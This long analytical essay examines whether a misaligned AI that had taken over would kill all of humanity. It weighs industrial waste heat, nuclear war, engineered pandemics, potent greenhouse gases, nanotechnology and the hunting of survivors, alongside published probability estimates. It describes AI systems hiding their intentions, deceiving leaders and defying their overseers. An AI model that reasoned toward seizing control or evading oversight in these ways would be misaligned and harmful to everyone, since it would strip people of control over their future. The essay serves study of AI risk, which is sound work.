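The impatient AI loses 1 per cent of everything it cares about by waiting a month, whatever it plans to do afterwards. That is about 600 million times the patient AI's loss. Much milder impatience would also change the answer. An AI that discounted the future by only 1 per cent a century would lose one part in 120,000 by waiting a month. So only an AI with almost perfect patience would lose almost nothing by sparing people, and nobody knows whether training would produce one.

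Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons an AI's slight concern for people might not keep them alive, but he notes that it would also make a takeover less likely. An AI that discounts the future by 1 per cent a month would value a reward ten years away at only 30 per cent of the same reward today, so it would have less reason to plan a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal from people now. This is less reassuring about an AI that already runs most of the world's industry and could take over next week than about one that would have to wait years for power.

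Letting people live would also mean giving up some sunlight. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth would take continual effort, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, and their heat could make the planet too hot for people unless the AI directed it elsewhere. Using lamps to grow food for people in shelters would take far fewer resources. Feeding everyone this way would take 80 terawatts, which is about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output and about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. To an AI that expected to reach billions of galaxies, however, the light of one star would hardly matter, and the delay would be a greater loss.

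### Which of these count as survival

If an AI kept the Earth habitable, people could go on living much as they do now, though without power over their future. If it kept people alive only in shelters, perhaps few would survive. An AI that cared more about the human species than about individual people could keep 10,000 people in a shelter and let the rest die. An AI's slight concern for humans is therefore more likely to prevent extinction than to save any particular person.

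Digital copies are harder to classify. If extinction means the death of every human being, humanity would be extinct in a world that contained only copies. Greenblatt, however, counts copying as death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. He also counts a copy that never runs as dead. His estimates of extinction therefore leave out some outcomes in which no human bodies remain.

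Many people would reject his definition. One commenter on his notes thought many religious people would rather die than have a machine digitise them and perhaps trade them to aliens. Soares said he was not confidently ruling out a small future for people on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer", but he doesn't count an AI's improved imitation of humanity as survival.

The distinction would matter less if scanning people to make copies saved the AI little time compared with sheltering them. In later comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt argued that the delays might be similar, because machines would have to find people and bring them in either way. The figure in the last row of the table would then be too low, and an AI willing to make copies might well keep people's bodies alive too.

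*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects people to survive without regaining control. It argues that an AI that decided to keep humanity alive would have no reason to do it badly, so people might live very well on the resources it allowed them. They would still lose almost all the other resources they could have reached.

### A tiny share of an enormous fortune

A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. About three galaxies pass out of reach each year. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI loses 25 billion stars by delaying a month.

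One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. If it killed 8 billion people, it would lose 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars. The commenter concludes that the AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but with those numbers it would accept a delay of only about fourteen minutes. This AI places some value on every person's life and would give up the whole solar system to keep people alive, but it would still kill everyone to avoid a month's delay.

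Another commenter makes the same objection using fruit as an example. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a world with people might put every resource to some use it liked better.

Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources even after learning how much those resources could buy. He thinks people show this concern, since even those who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or exterminate aliens for their planet when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. A critic answered that this is a human failure to take large numbers seriously, and that a highly capable AI would be unlikely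 to share it.

Greenblatt has the better account of how people behave, but people also tend to treat killing as forbidden, whatever the profit. An AI might learn such a rule. One commenter on Soares's post expects an AI trained on human culture to pick up some respect for other beings' boundaries, which would lead it to leave people alone without giving them anything more. Such an AI would not need to weigh human lives against galaxies. But after a takeover, the AI would already have ignored people's wishes on a vast scale, so its rule would have to allow seizing the world but forbid killing the inhabitants. This isn't absurd, since human conquerors have sometimes followed such a rule.

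### Where slight concern might come from

Training is the most direct way an AI could come to care about people. Developers train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for being helpful and considerate. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, so an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, and they care at least slightly about weaker creatures, although they evolved without anyone designing them to be kind.

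In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares replies that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work. Those details would differ in a very different kind of mind, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. Power might also corrupt it in ways nobody had thought to guard against.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection with examples of how slight concern could go wrong, though they don't expect any of them to happen. An AI that wanted to preserve people might want to edit them first, just as people who love nature might want to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive. It might grant every human wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count every animal equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber all other animals.

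The examples give more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that people would survive. People who had to live by the values of the 2020s would be alive, and so might people whom an AI had edited, depending on how much of them remained. Only some of the examples, such as the fatal wish, end in extinction. Christiano also objects that someone who sincerely wanted to help another creature would usually try something else if it hated the help on offer. In that exchange, Soares became somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep people and change them to suit itself, and thought the argument supported a chance of at least one in a thousand.

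An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive in exchange for something it wanted from others. In the simplest case, it might later meet aliens who valued other species and would trade with it for the humans. A stranger version, called *acausal trade*, involves parties that can never communicate. Each works out what the other would want and acts accordingly, expecting the other to do the same. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its AI could run simulations of AIs that believed they had just taken over a world, and reward those that spared the inhabitants. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people.

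This reason could be strong even if the AI thought a test unlikely. Suppose it saw one chance in a million that it was in a simulation and would lose everything if it killed people. Its expected loss from killing them would be far larger than the one part in 60 billion of its resources needed to spare them. But the same reasoning would apply to a simulator who wanted people dead, so the AI would have to judge which kind of simulator was more likely.

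Soares accepts that friendly aliens might buy stored human minds, but he doubts that trade would do much for people. Anyone who could pay an AI would have countless other things to buy from it, and he asks why they would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. Another critic of the notes pointed out that buyers might prefer a perfectly preserved copy to a living population that kept changing. Trade could give an AI a reason to spare people, but it is a poor one to rely on, because it depends on the wishes of beings that nobody has ever observed and on the AI taking those wishes seriously before it has done irreversible damage.

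In his later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give it sufficient reason to do so at about 75 per cent, but this relies on the large assumptions that the AI would care about such trades and that nobody would offer more for a different outcome. He also agreed that the two chances are linked, because if humans would not spend resources to save people in another world, kindness is probably rarer among both AIs and their trading partners.

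A commenter who accepted the general form of Greenblatt's argument put the chance that an AI would have even slight concern for people at only 10 to 15 per cent. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1 per cent from training. The commenter reasoned that if alignment worked well enough to make an AI care about people in the right way, a takeover would probably not happen. This is a good reason to expect less kindness from AIs that take over than from AIs in general. But the 1 per cent estimate depends on alignment nearly always succeeding or failing as a whole, and an AI might well learn to avoid killing people without learning to obey them.

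Yudkowsky and Soares consider survival a remote possibility. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor could conceivably save the friend's life at the cost of permanent paralysis, but nobody would mention that in the warning. The comparison is fair as advice about whether to build such an AI, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the AI would be to kill everyone.

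### When slight concern would not be enough

An AI might care slightly about people and still never get round to saving them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of very minor priorities that need very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Thinking about such a priority often takes more resources than acting on it. This would be less of an obstacle for an AI with several hundred million copies, since assigning one copy to the problem would use only a few billionths of its workforce. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

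Another slight preference could also outweigh an AI's slight concern for people. If an AI is willing to use a billionth of its resources on a minor wish, that wish might be to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, or to improve it by a standard that doesn't include people. The AI could move people somewhere else first, but only if it cared enough about them to use resources on that.

Competition between AIs is a more serious danger. Christiano considered it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A month's delay hardly matters to an AI with no rival, but it can leave an AI far behind a rival that is still growing. An AI that pauses for a month while its rival keeps building ends up about 6 per cent smaller than the rival if industry doubles every year, and half the rival's size if industry doubles every month. An AI that feared war might not accept either disadvantage,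 even if it would gladly have spared people in peacetime.

Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would remove the pressure to race, but everyone's survival would then depend on what that AI cared about. If there were several AIs, one that cared about people could offer the others something in return for sparing humanity. The AIs could also all agree to slow down, so that none fell behind. They would need a way to detect cheating, and they would have to reach the agreement before the fastest-growing AI made the Earth too hot to live on.

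## Other ways an AI might kill people, and which critics reject

If industrial growth stopped before heat killed everyone, billions might still starve, but people in cooler regions could go on farming. Humanity would become extinct only if something else killed these survivors. Axios groups the usual fears into two paths, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. On either path, people might die from a disease, a war or a deliberately heated atmosphere, and automated industry could supply the laboratories, factories and robots.

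Two of the stories by Critch and Tsimerman connect industry to killing in this way. In one, which sets robotics companies against governments, a company uses its robots to develop a pathogen and a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the pathogen and tries to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die within months. In the other, two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, then win a war with help from human allies. They keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while quietly building an economy that doesn't need people. Then they harvest plants, animals and people for fuel and building material.

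### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025). They tried to disprove it by working out what an AI would have to do to cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and what would stand in its way. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

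They were most confident that nuclear war would not cause extinction. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired them all, Vermeer writes, there would be too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A broader RAND risk assessment in 2024 had also judged nuclear war unlikely to threaten extinction.

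ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes the study's finding that AI could not start such a war "at present", because the command systems have strict safeguards. The study warned that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. An AI might also deceive leaders with false messages or technical data. Such a war could kill an enormous number of people, but it would also destroy the power stations and human repair crews that the AI might still need.

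The researchers found disease harder to dismiss. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they could not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic, though they could not determine whether it was likely. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. A disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 5,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.99994 per cent of humanity. An AI would therefore have to find and kill survivors after the pandemic had spread. It would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to do this, and an industrial expansion would produce millions of such robots.

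The climate risk depends on which gases are involved. If AI only sped up the warming that people already cause, Vermeer expects that some people would survive by moving, to the poles if necessary. But industry can also make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, some of which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. The study called this a true extinction threat that could falsify its own hypothesis, although it found AI's contribution unclear. Vermeer's article sounds more reassuring than that result justifies.

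The study also says that nobody could heat the planet in this way unintentionally, because it would mean hiding the work from human observers. But an AI that already ran the world's chemical plants would have no need to hide, because the observers couldn't stop it. If the plastics industry doubled in size eight times, today's plastic output would be less than half of one per cent of its production. Gases in that quantity could make the Earth deadly long before waste heat did. An AI that only wanted more factories would have no reason to release them, though they could escape as a by-product that it didn't bother to contain.

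By any of these routes, the researchers concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. An AI in charge of self-sufficient industry would lack only the objective, since it would already control the physical systems, could run without people, and would have much less need to persuade anyone.

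In the industrial argument, an AI need not intend to cause extinction, because people would die as a side effect. The Sociable reports that the study found extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". But the study examined only three mechanisms, and industry that overheats the planet or takes all the farmland was not among them. It is therefore weak evidence against the industrial argument, and much stronger evidence against the idea that an AI could kill everyone quickly with today's infrastructure.

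The researchers acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the scholarly literature, notes that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped people out if they had happened now. A few thousand survivors would be less likely to withstand such an event than today's population.

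Vermeer argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up by stopping development to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He instead recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving disease surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make it harder for any attacker, human or machine, to cause extinction, as long as governments could still enforce them.

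### An AI that could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit group, replied that RAND had set the wrong test, because those who seize power over a country seldom do it by killing everyone there. The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of some 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. An AI might likewise need to kill very few people to gain control, particularly if it could hire helpers or shape what people believed. Afterwards it could cause extinction by any means it liked, and could take billions of years to do so.

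Isolation protects survivors much less if an AI has years to find them. Suppose a pandemic leaves 800,000 people in 800 communities of a thousand each. An AI that depends on human workers for its power might have only days before its computers fail, and most of the communities would outlast it. An AI with self-sufficient industry could track down one community a week and reach them all in about fifteen years.

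One reader objected that this unfairly changes the argument, because loss of control does not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity. That is right about a single attack, but an AI in control could attack again, prevent survivors from farming, or keep building until they had nowhere left to live.

The Rotterdam comparison is less convincing about the takeover itself. Most Dutch people could expect to survive an occupation, but people who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have far less reason to surrender, although the AI might be able to hide its intentions. The reply also doesn't explain why the AI would keep killing after it took control. An AI that had killed some people to gain power would have less reason to kill the rest once they were powerless, unless it wanted their land or feared that they would build a rival.

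The group also complained that RAND examined three mechanisms without explaining why an AI much smarter than people would limit itself to those.

### Nanotechnology

The best-known addition to RAND's list is nanotechnology. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligent AI could design microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same time. He says a real superintelligence could do at least this well. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* investigates the claim, drawing on answers from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, to questions about the experimental side. The title comes from Yudkowsky's name for the machines, which he imagined as bacteria made of something like diamond.

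Building them would require *mechanosynthesis*, in which a machine positions molecules so that they react at a chosen place. Drexler's proposed machine for this is a "molecular assembler". *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at Rice University. Smalley argued that a machine cannot control a reaction just by pushing one atom into place. It must also guide the surrounding atoms, which requires something very much like an enzyme, and the enzymes in living things work in water, which rules out a great deal of chemistry. Drexler answered that his machines would position reactive molecules without needing a separate finger for each atom. He had in mind factories with tiny conveyors and positioning devices, which are very different from a swarm loose in the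 atmosphere.

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that only a few small non-profits were explicitly working on the subject and that academics gave it little explicit attention. Related fields were active, including building with DNA and microscopes that scan a surface with a very fine probe.

Thinking harder would not remove the practical difficulties. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company has said that existing chemistry software is far from precise enough to plan such reactions reliably. The computing needed for a sufficiently accurate calculation rises with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much. Approximations need less computing, but even simplified simulations take days or weeks, and experimenters find it hard to get real molecules to match them. An AI might discover better approximations, but it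 would still need laboratory experiments to find out which ones to trust.

Yudkowsky has also argued that machines could be made much stronger than living things, because the forces that hold folded proteins in shape are weak, like static cling. Critics objected that this misdescribes biology, since the molecules in every living cell contain strong covalent bonds. He has since mostly replaced "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded", partly to avoid suggesting that his argument depends on making diamond. But bacteria are also full of covalent bonds, as one critic pointed out, so the new term does not distinguish the proposed machines from them.

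The better reply to the chemists is that slow progress by a few human scientists is little guide to what a million superintelligent AIs could achieve in a few years. If a general-purpose molecular factory is physically possible, the AIs might find a route to it that people have missed. The person who made this argument accepted that ordinary human science would probably not produce one within our lifetimes, and thought that AIs that needed ten years or more would probably have better ways to take over. The case for nanotechnology therefore depends on whether such machines can exist and whether very capable AIs could develop them quickly, and nobody has good evidence about either.

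Industrial expansion doesn't require nanotechnology, since Binder's one-year doubling time relies on existing production methods. Nanotechnology would mainly make the expansion faster. If nanotechnology is impossible, MIRI's timetable of a few months would be much harder to defend, and people would have more time to respond.

Killing on a large scale has rarely needed exotic technology. People have killed something like 80 per cent of the world's chimpanzees in about a century, largely by destroying their habitat, hunting them and spreading disease, even though killing them is illegal. But the other 20 per cent remain, so such methods can fall well short of causing extinction.

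### Walsh's five scenarios

In September 2026 Walsh ranked five scenarios for the Australian Human Rights Institute, roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, which he thinks is also the order from least to most probable. In the first, a superintelligence kills people in a way that only another superintelligence could foresee. He says that asking people to imagine it is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. The second is paperclip factories, which he expects planning rules and protesters to obstruct. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* describes his three more concrete scenarios, which are, in order, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and social disruption through misinformation.

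Walsh is right to distrust a scenario with no content, because nobody can check it. After his resignation, Coxon acknowledged that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it, ABC News reports. The usual defence is that a beginner can predict that Stockfish will win a game of chess without predicting any of its moves. But Stockfish has won many games, and the rules of chess guarantee that a strong enough player who gets a good position can win. No AI has tried to kill everyone, and the physical world limits even a very clever attacker, as RAND's figures on warheads and survivors show.

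On pandemics, Walsh cites a Stanford experiment in which researchers used AI to design 16 new viruses. He takes some comfort in the fact that viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal, and that one that kills too fast has less chance to spread. COVID-19 killed under 1 per cent of humanity, and he thinks modern medicine and sanitation would make the Black Death far less devastating today. These are good reasons not to expect extinction from a natural outbreak, but they are less reassuring about a deliberate attack, the case RAND could not rule out.

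Walsh is more worried than RAND about nuclear weapons. Human and technical errors have nearly started nuclear wars several times. Military networks are supposed to be isolated from the internet, but in 2010 the Stuxnet worm disabled Iranian centrifuges after reaching them on a USB drive. False intelligence generated by AI could also push commanders into a disastrous decision. These are ways a nuclear war could start, and they don't contradict RAND's finding that one would probably leave survivors. Misinformation is the clearest example of aScenario that could easily begin but is unlikely to kill everyone. It is already common and could do great damage, but it could hardly kill the last few thousand people unless it led to something else on the list.

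### Doubts about the people giving the warning

Other critics focus less on pathogens or factories than on the people warning about them. The science writer Philip Ball argued in an October 2026 essay for the British magazine Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He finds it odd that the panic began when a 27-year-old junior researcher resigned, since the researcher's claims were years old. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In his view, the companies have drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The danger then seems to prove their genius, and if technical progress also seems inevitable, nobody asks whether they should be building the technology.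 He concludes that the real counter-argument concerns this framing rather than numbers or probabilities.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the extinction arguments "don't really hold water". He called them science fiction that tempts the leading companies because it helps them recruit certain kinds of people. If the arguments fail, they contain a faulty step that a critic can point out. The recruitment benefit explains why companies might repeat the arguments, but it doesn't show that they are false, since companies can also have selfish reasons to repeat something true.

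Motives do matter when a claim rests on the speaker's authority. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is a personal judgement. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called it "not unreasonable" on British television, he lent it his reputation but gave no calculation to support it. Ball is right that interviewers should have asked for more. Knowing how to train an AI model also doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics, nuclear winter or the planet's heat balance.

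However, the motives are more mixed than his account suggests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals also has an obvious reason to play the dangers down. More importantly, readers can check much of the industrial argument without trusting anybody in the industry. Balbi and Lingam's temperature thresholds and the number of warheads in RAND's study don't depend on AI companies. The framing can explain why extinction gets so much attention, but judging whether it could happen still requires looking at the numbers.

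### The mechanisms compared

The table covers only objections to the mechanisms, since doubts about motives would apply equally to every row.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Who finds it implausible, and why | Best reply | Does it need an industrial expansion first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and loss of farmland as side effects | Many doublings of industry that nobody stops | Walsh: permits, courts and protesters would obstruct the factories | Governments in a race could override them, and an AI in control could ignore them | Yes |
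| Nuclear war | Access to launch systems, or leaders whom an AI has deceived | Vermeer and colleagues: too few warheads to kill everyone | Survivors would be more vulnerable to whatever came next | No |
| Engineered disease | A pathogen, the means to spread it, and a way to reach isolated survivors | Walsh: viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal | RAND could not rule out a deliberate attack with follow-up | Not to start, but capable robots would help to reach survivors |
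| Faster ordinary warming | Much higher carbon dioxide emissions | Vermeer: people could move as far as the poles | It could still kill many people and weaken the rest | No |
| Far stronger greenhouse gases | Large-scale chemical production that nobody stops | Vermeer and colleagues accept the threat, but doubt that it could happen unintentionally and find AI's part in it unclear | An AI that ran the chemical industry would not have to hide | No, but expansion would make it much easier |
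| Nanotechnology | Self-copying microscopic machines that nobody knows how to build | Smalley: controlling the reactions would take something like an enzyme | Very capable AIs might find a route that people have missed | No, though it could greatly speed one up |
| Killing survivors slowly after a takeover | Secure control, machines that need no people, and a lasting reason to kill | Christiano: sparing people would take so little that slight concern could be enough | A truly indifferent AI would not have even slight concern | It needs self-sufficient industry, though not necessarily a large one |
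| Social disruption through misinformation | Falsehoods that turn people against one another | By Vermeer's standard, the collapse of society is not extinction | It could lead to a war or weaken resistance to a takeover | No |
| A method nobody can foresee | An AI far cleverer than people | Walsh: the least probable of his five, and impossible to examine | A weak chess player can expect to lose without knowing how | Unknown |

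## Putting probabilities on the steps

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates probabilities for the main extinction mechanisms, assuming that misaligned AI systems have already taken over. He counts humanity as extinct only if everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. His inputs are guesses, but he shows most of the arithmetic, so readers can change any input they disagree with and recalculate.

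### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, because it cared about them or because someone would trade for their survival. He gives a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or was racing a rival. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70.

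There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, which lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. Some AIs also might not want to expand industry quickly. After both adjustments, Greenblatt estimates about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

He doesn't explain how he gets from 25 to 15. He may be assuming that an AI with no motivation to spare people would kill them all, while an AI whose slight motivation fell short would still leave some alive. If so, his extinction figure depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent, and the commenter who put the chance of slight concern at only 10 to 15 per cent would have to put extinction from industry at up to 85 or 90 per cent.

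The 85 per cent looks slightly high next to Greenblatt's later figures of 35 per cent for an AI's own concern and 75 per cent for trade. If the two were independent, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one was enough. Because they tend to go together, the combined chance is between 75 and 84 per cent.

He then adds two other causes of death. An AI might want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, which he thinks has an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. The takeover itself might also kill people. Where industry has not already caused extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The total chance of extinction is

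15% + 4% + (0.85 × 5%) ≈ 23%,

which he rounds up to about 25. Industry accounts for nearly two thirds of it.

In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. Total expected deaths are therefore 25% + (0.75 × 35%), or about half of humanity. This is an average over very different outcomes, so the death of about half of humanity isn't necessarily the most likely result.

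### Whether people would fight back

John Clark Levin, who generally thinks highly of Greenblatt's work, published several objections to this estimate in 2026. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little chance of anything in between.

Levin's first objection is that people would resist desperately if they learned that industry was going to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For people to die only as a side effect, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also, oddly, have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, even if that was harder, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them afterwards.

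This is a good objection to the idea of passive death, but resistance doesn't necessarily make extinction less likely. Under Greenblatt's figures, industry kills a large share of humanity in 25 of 100 takeovers, and everyone in 15 of those 25. Suppose people fight back in all 25, and the AI exterminates them whenever they lose. If they win five times, extinctions rise from 15 to 20. Resistance reduces extinctions only if people win more than ten of the 25 fights. They would rarely win, because after a takeover the AI already has effectively all the power.

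After a takeover, Levin's point mostly changes the expected cause of extinction from neglect to deliberate killing. Before a takeover, it is a reason for hope, because people who saw machines spreading over farmland might fight while the AI still needed human workers, and they might win. A reader who finds Levin persuasive should therefore assign a lower probability to a takeover, but not to extinction after one.

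Levin may also overestimate how often an AI would respond to resistance with extermination. An AI with secure control of the world's weapons and factories could disarm people, or ignore them if they could not damage anything it valued. His argument is strongest for an AI that has most of the power but could still lose it.

### Whether most would die, or all

Levin also thinks that an AI would kill around half of humanity only if its abilities and intentions fell within a narrow range. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share, such as 35 or 50 per cent. A crash has to be within a narrow range of speeds and angles to kill about half the passengers.

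He adds that societies tend to hold up until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated.

The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers are all in the same crash, while humanity is spread over every continent. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, which is the kind of intermediate result that Levin considers unlikely. The collapse of hospitals or armies could explain a sudden rise in deaths, but not why deaths would continue until nobody was left, since RAND found that the last few survivors are by far the hardest to kill.

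His conclusion applies better to heat than to disease. Energy use has to double only about three times to go from producing heat that kills many people to producing heat that kills nearly everyone, so an industry that kept growing fast would soon pass through the middle range. For a large minority to survive, the industry would have to stop growing at the right time, or the AI would have to shelter some people but not others. Greenblatt's intermediate outcomes are plausible mainly because an AI with slight concern for people might do either.

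### Whether the AI would do the sums

Sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even slight concern for them might be enough, but Levin's remaining objection is that the AI might not weigh the choice sensibly. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they are usually lapsing into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. He imagines a future AI running a physics experiment that upsets its whole understanding of the world, and then trying to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

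The example is far-fetched, but the general point is relevant to Greenblatt's 20 per cent, which includes the chance that an AI would be irrational or make a mistake. If that figure were 50 per cent, the chance that slight concern would save people would fall from 68 to about 43 per cent. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins gives some support for a higher figure because it mentions motivated reasoning and recklessness, though those models were much less deranged than the AI Levin imagines.

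An irrational AI would also be worse at taking over. It would have to hide its intentions for years, and then run mines and power stations well enough to keep industry doubling. The more erratic the AI, the less likely it would be to reach the stage where its attitude to people decides whether they live.

### Levin's own figures

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or that an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent. The 29 per cent isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, because only Greenblatt's figures assume a takeover. Levin's category is also broader, because it includes the zoo-like outcome, which Greenblatt wouldn't count as extinction.

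Levin says that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent. Levin's figures produce the 89 per cent if takeovers account for all of the 29 and 8 per cent and none of the 63, and if the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 0.89. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would be 33 ÷ 47, or about 70 per cent.

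Greenblatt and Levin agree that the dispute should change few people's actions. Greenblatt says this would hold even if the chance of extinction after a takeover were 90 per cent instead of 10, since a takeover would be terrible either way. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeovers, but it makes a ninefold difference to someone estimating how likely extinction is.

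### From a takeover to an overall probability

The overall chance of extinction by this route is the product of three probabilities: that AI takes over, that industry then grows enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, and that the AI spares nobody. Each is the probability given that the earlier events have happened. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary readers considering the rest of this century. Their figures for takeover and expansion are illustrative assumptions, not published estimates.

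| Step | Pessimistic reader | Optimistic reader | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Industry then makes the Earth uninhabitable | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| The AI spares nobody | 85% | 15% | 5.7 |
| All three | 38% | 0.3% | about 130 |

The pessimist's 85 per cent is based on the commenter's doubts about slight concern. The optimist's 15 per cent is the chance that an AI would have no motivation to spare people, since Greenblatt puts the chance of some motivation at 85 per cent. His estimate for extinction from industrial expansion also happens to be 15 per cent, but it already allows for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. Multiplying that estimate by a separate chance of expansion would count the doubt about expansion twice.

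The pessimist's total is about 130 times the optimist's, and the largest part of that gap comes from their disagreement about the chance of a takeover. If the optimist accepted the pessimist's estimate of that chance and changed nothing else, the optimist's total would rise to 3 per cent. Their disagreement about whether an AI would spare people matters too, but if they resolved it, their totals would still differ by a factor of more than 20.

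Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer if a reader estimates each one separately and ignores facts that affect several of them. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 40 per cent chance of a takeover and a 90 per cent chance of ruinous expansion after one. If it is slow, the chances are 2 and 20 per cent. The averages are 21 and 55 per cent, which multiply to about 12 per cent. The correct answer is about 18 per cent, because nearly all the takeovers happen in the fast case, where ruinous expansion is also more likely.

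Other links between the steps work in the opposite direction. Impatience makes an AI less likely to plan a long takeover, but more likely to kill people if it takes over. Splitting the argument into more steps can also make the estimate too low, since people rarely feel sure enough to give any step more than 90 per cent. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to about 35 per cent, even if several of them are parts of one event.

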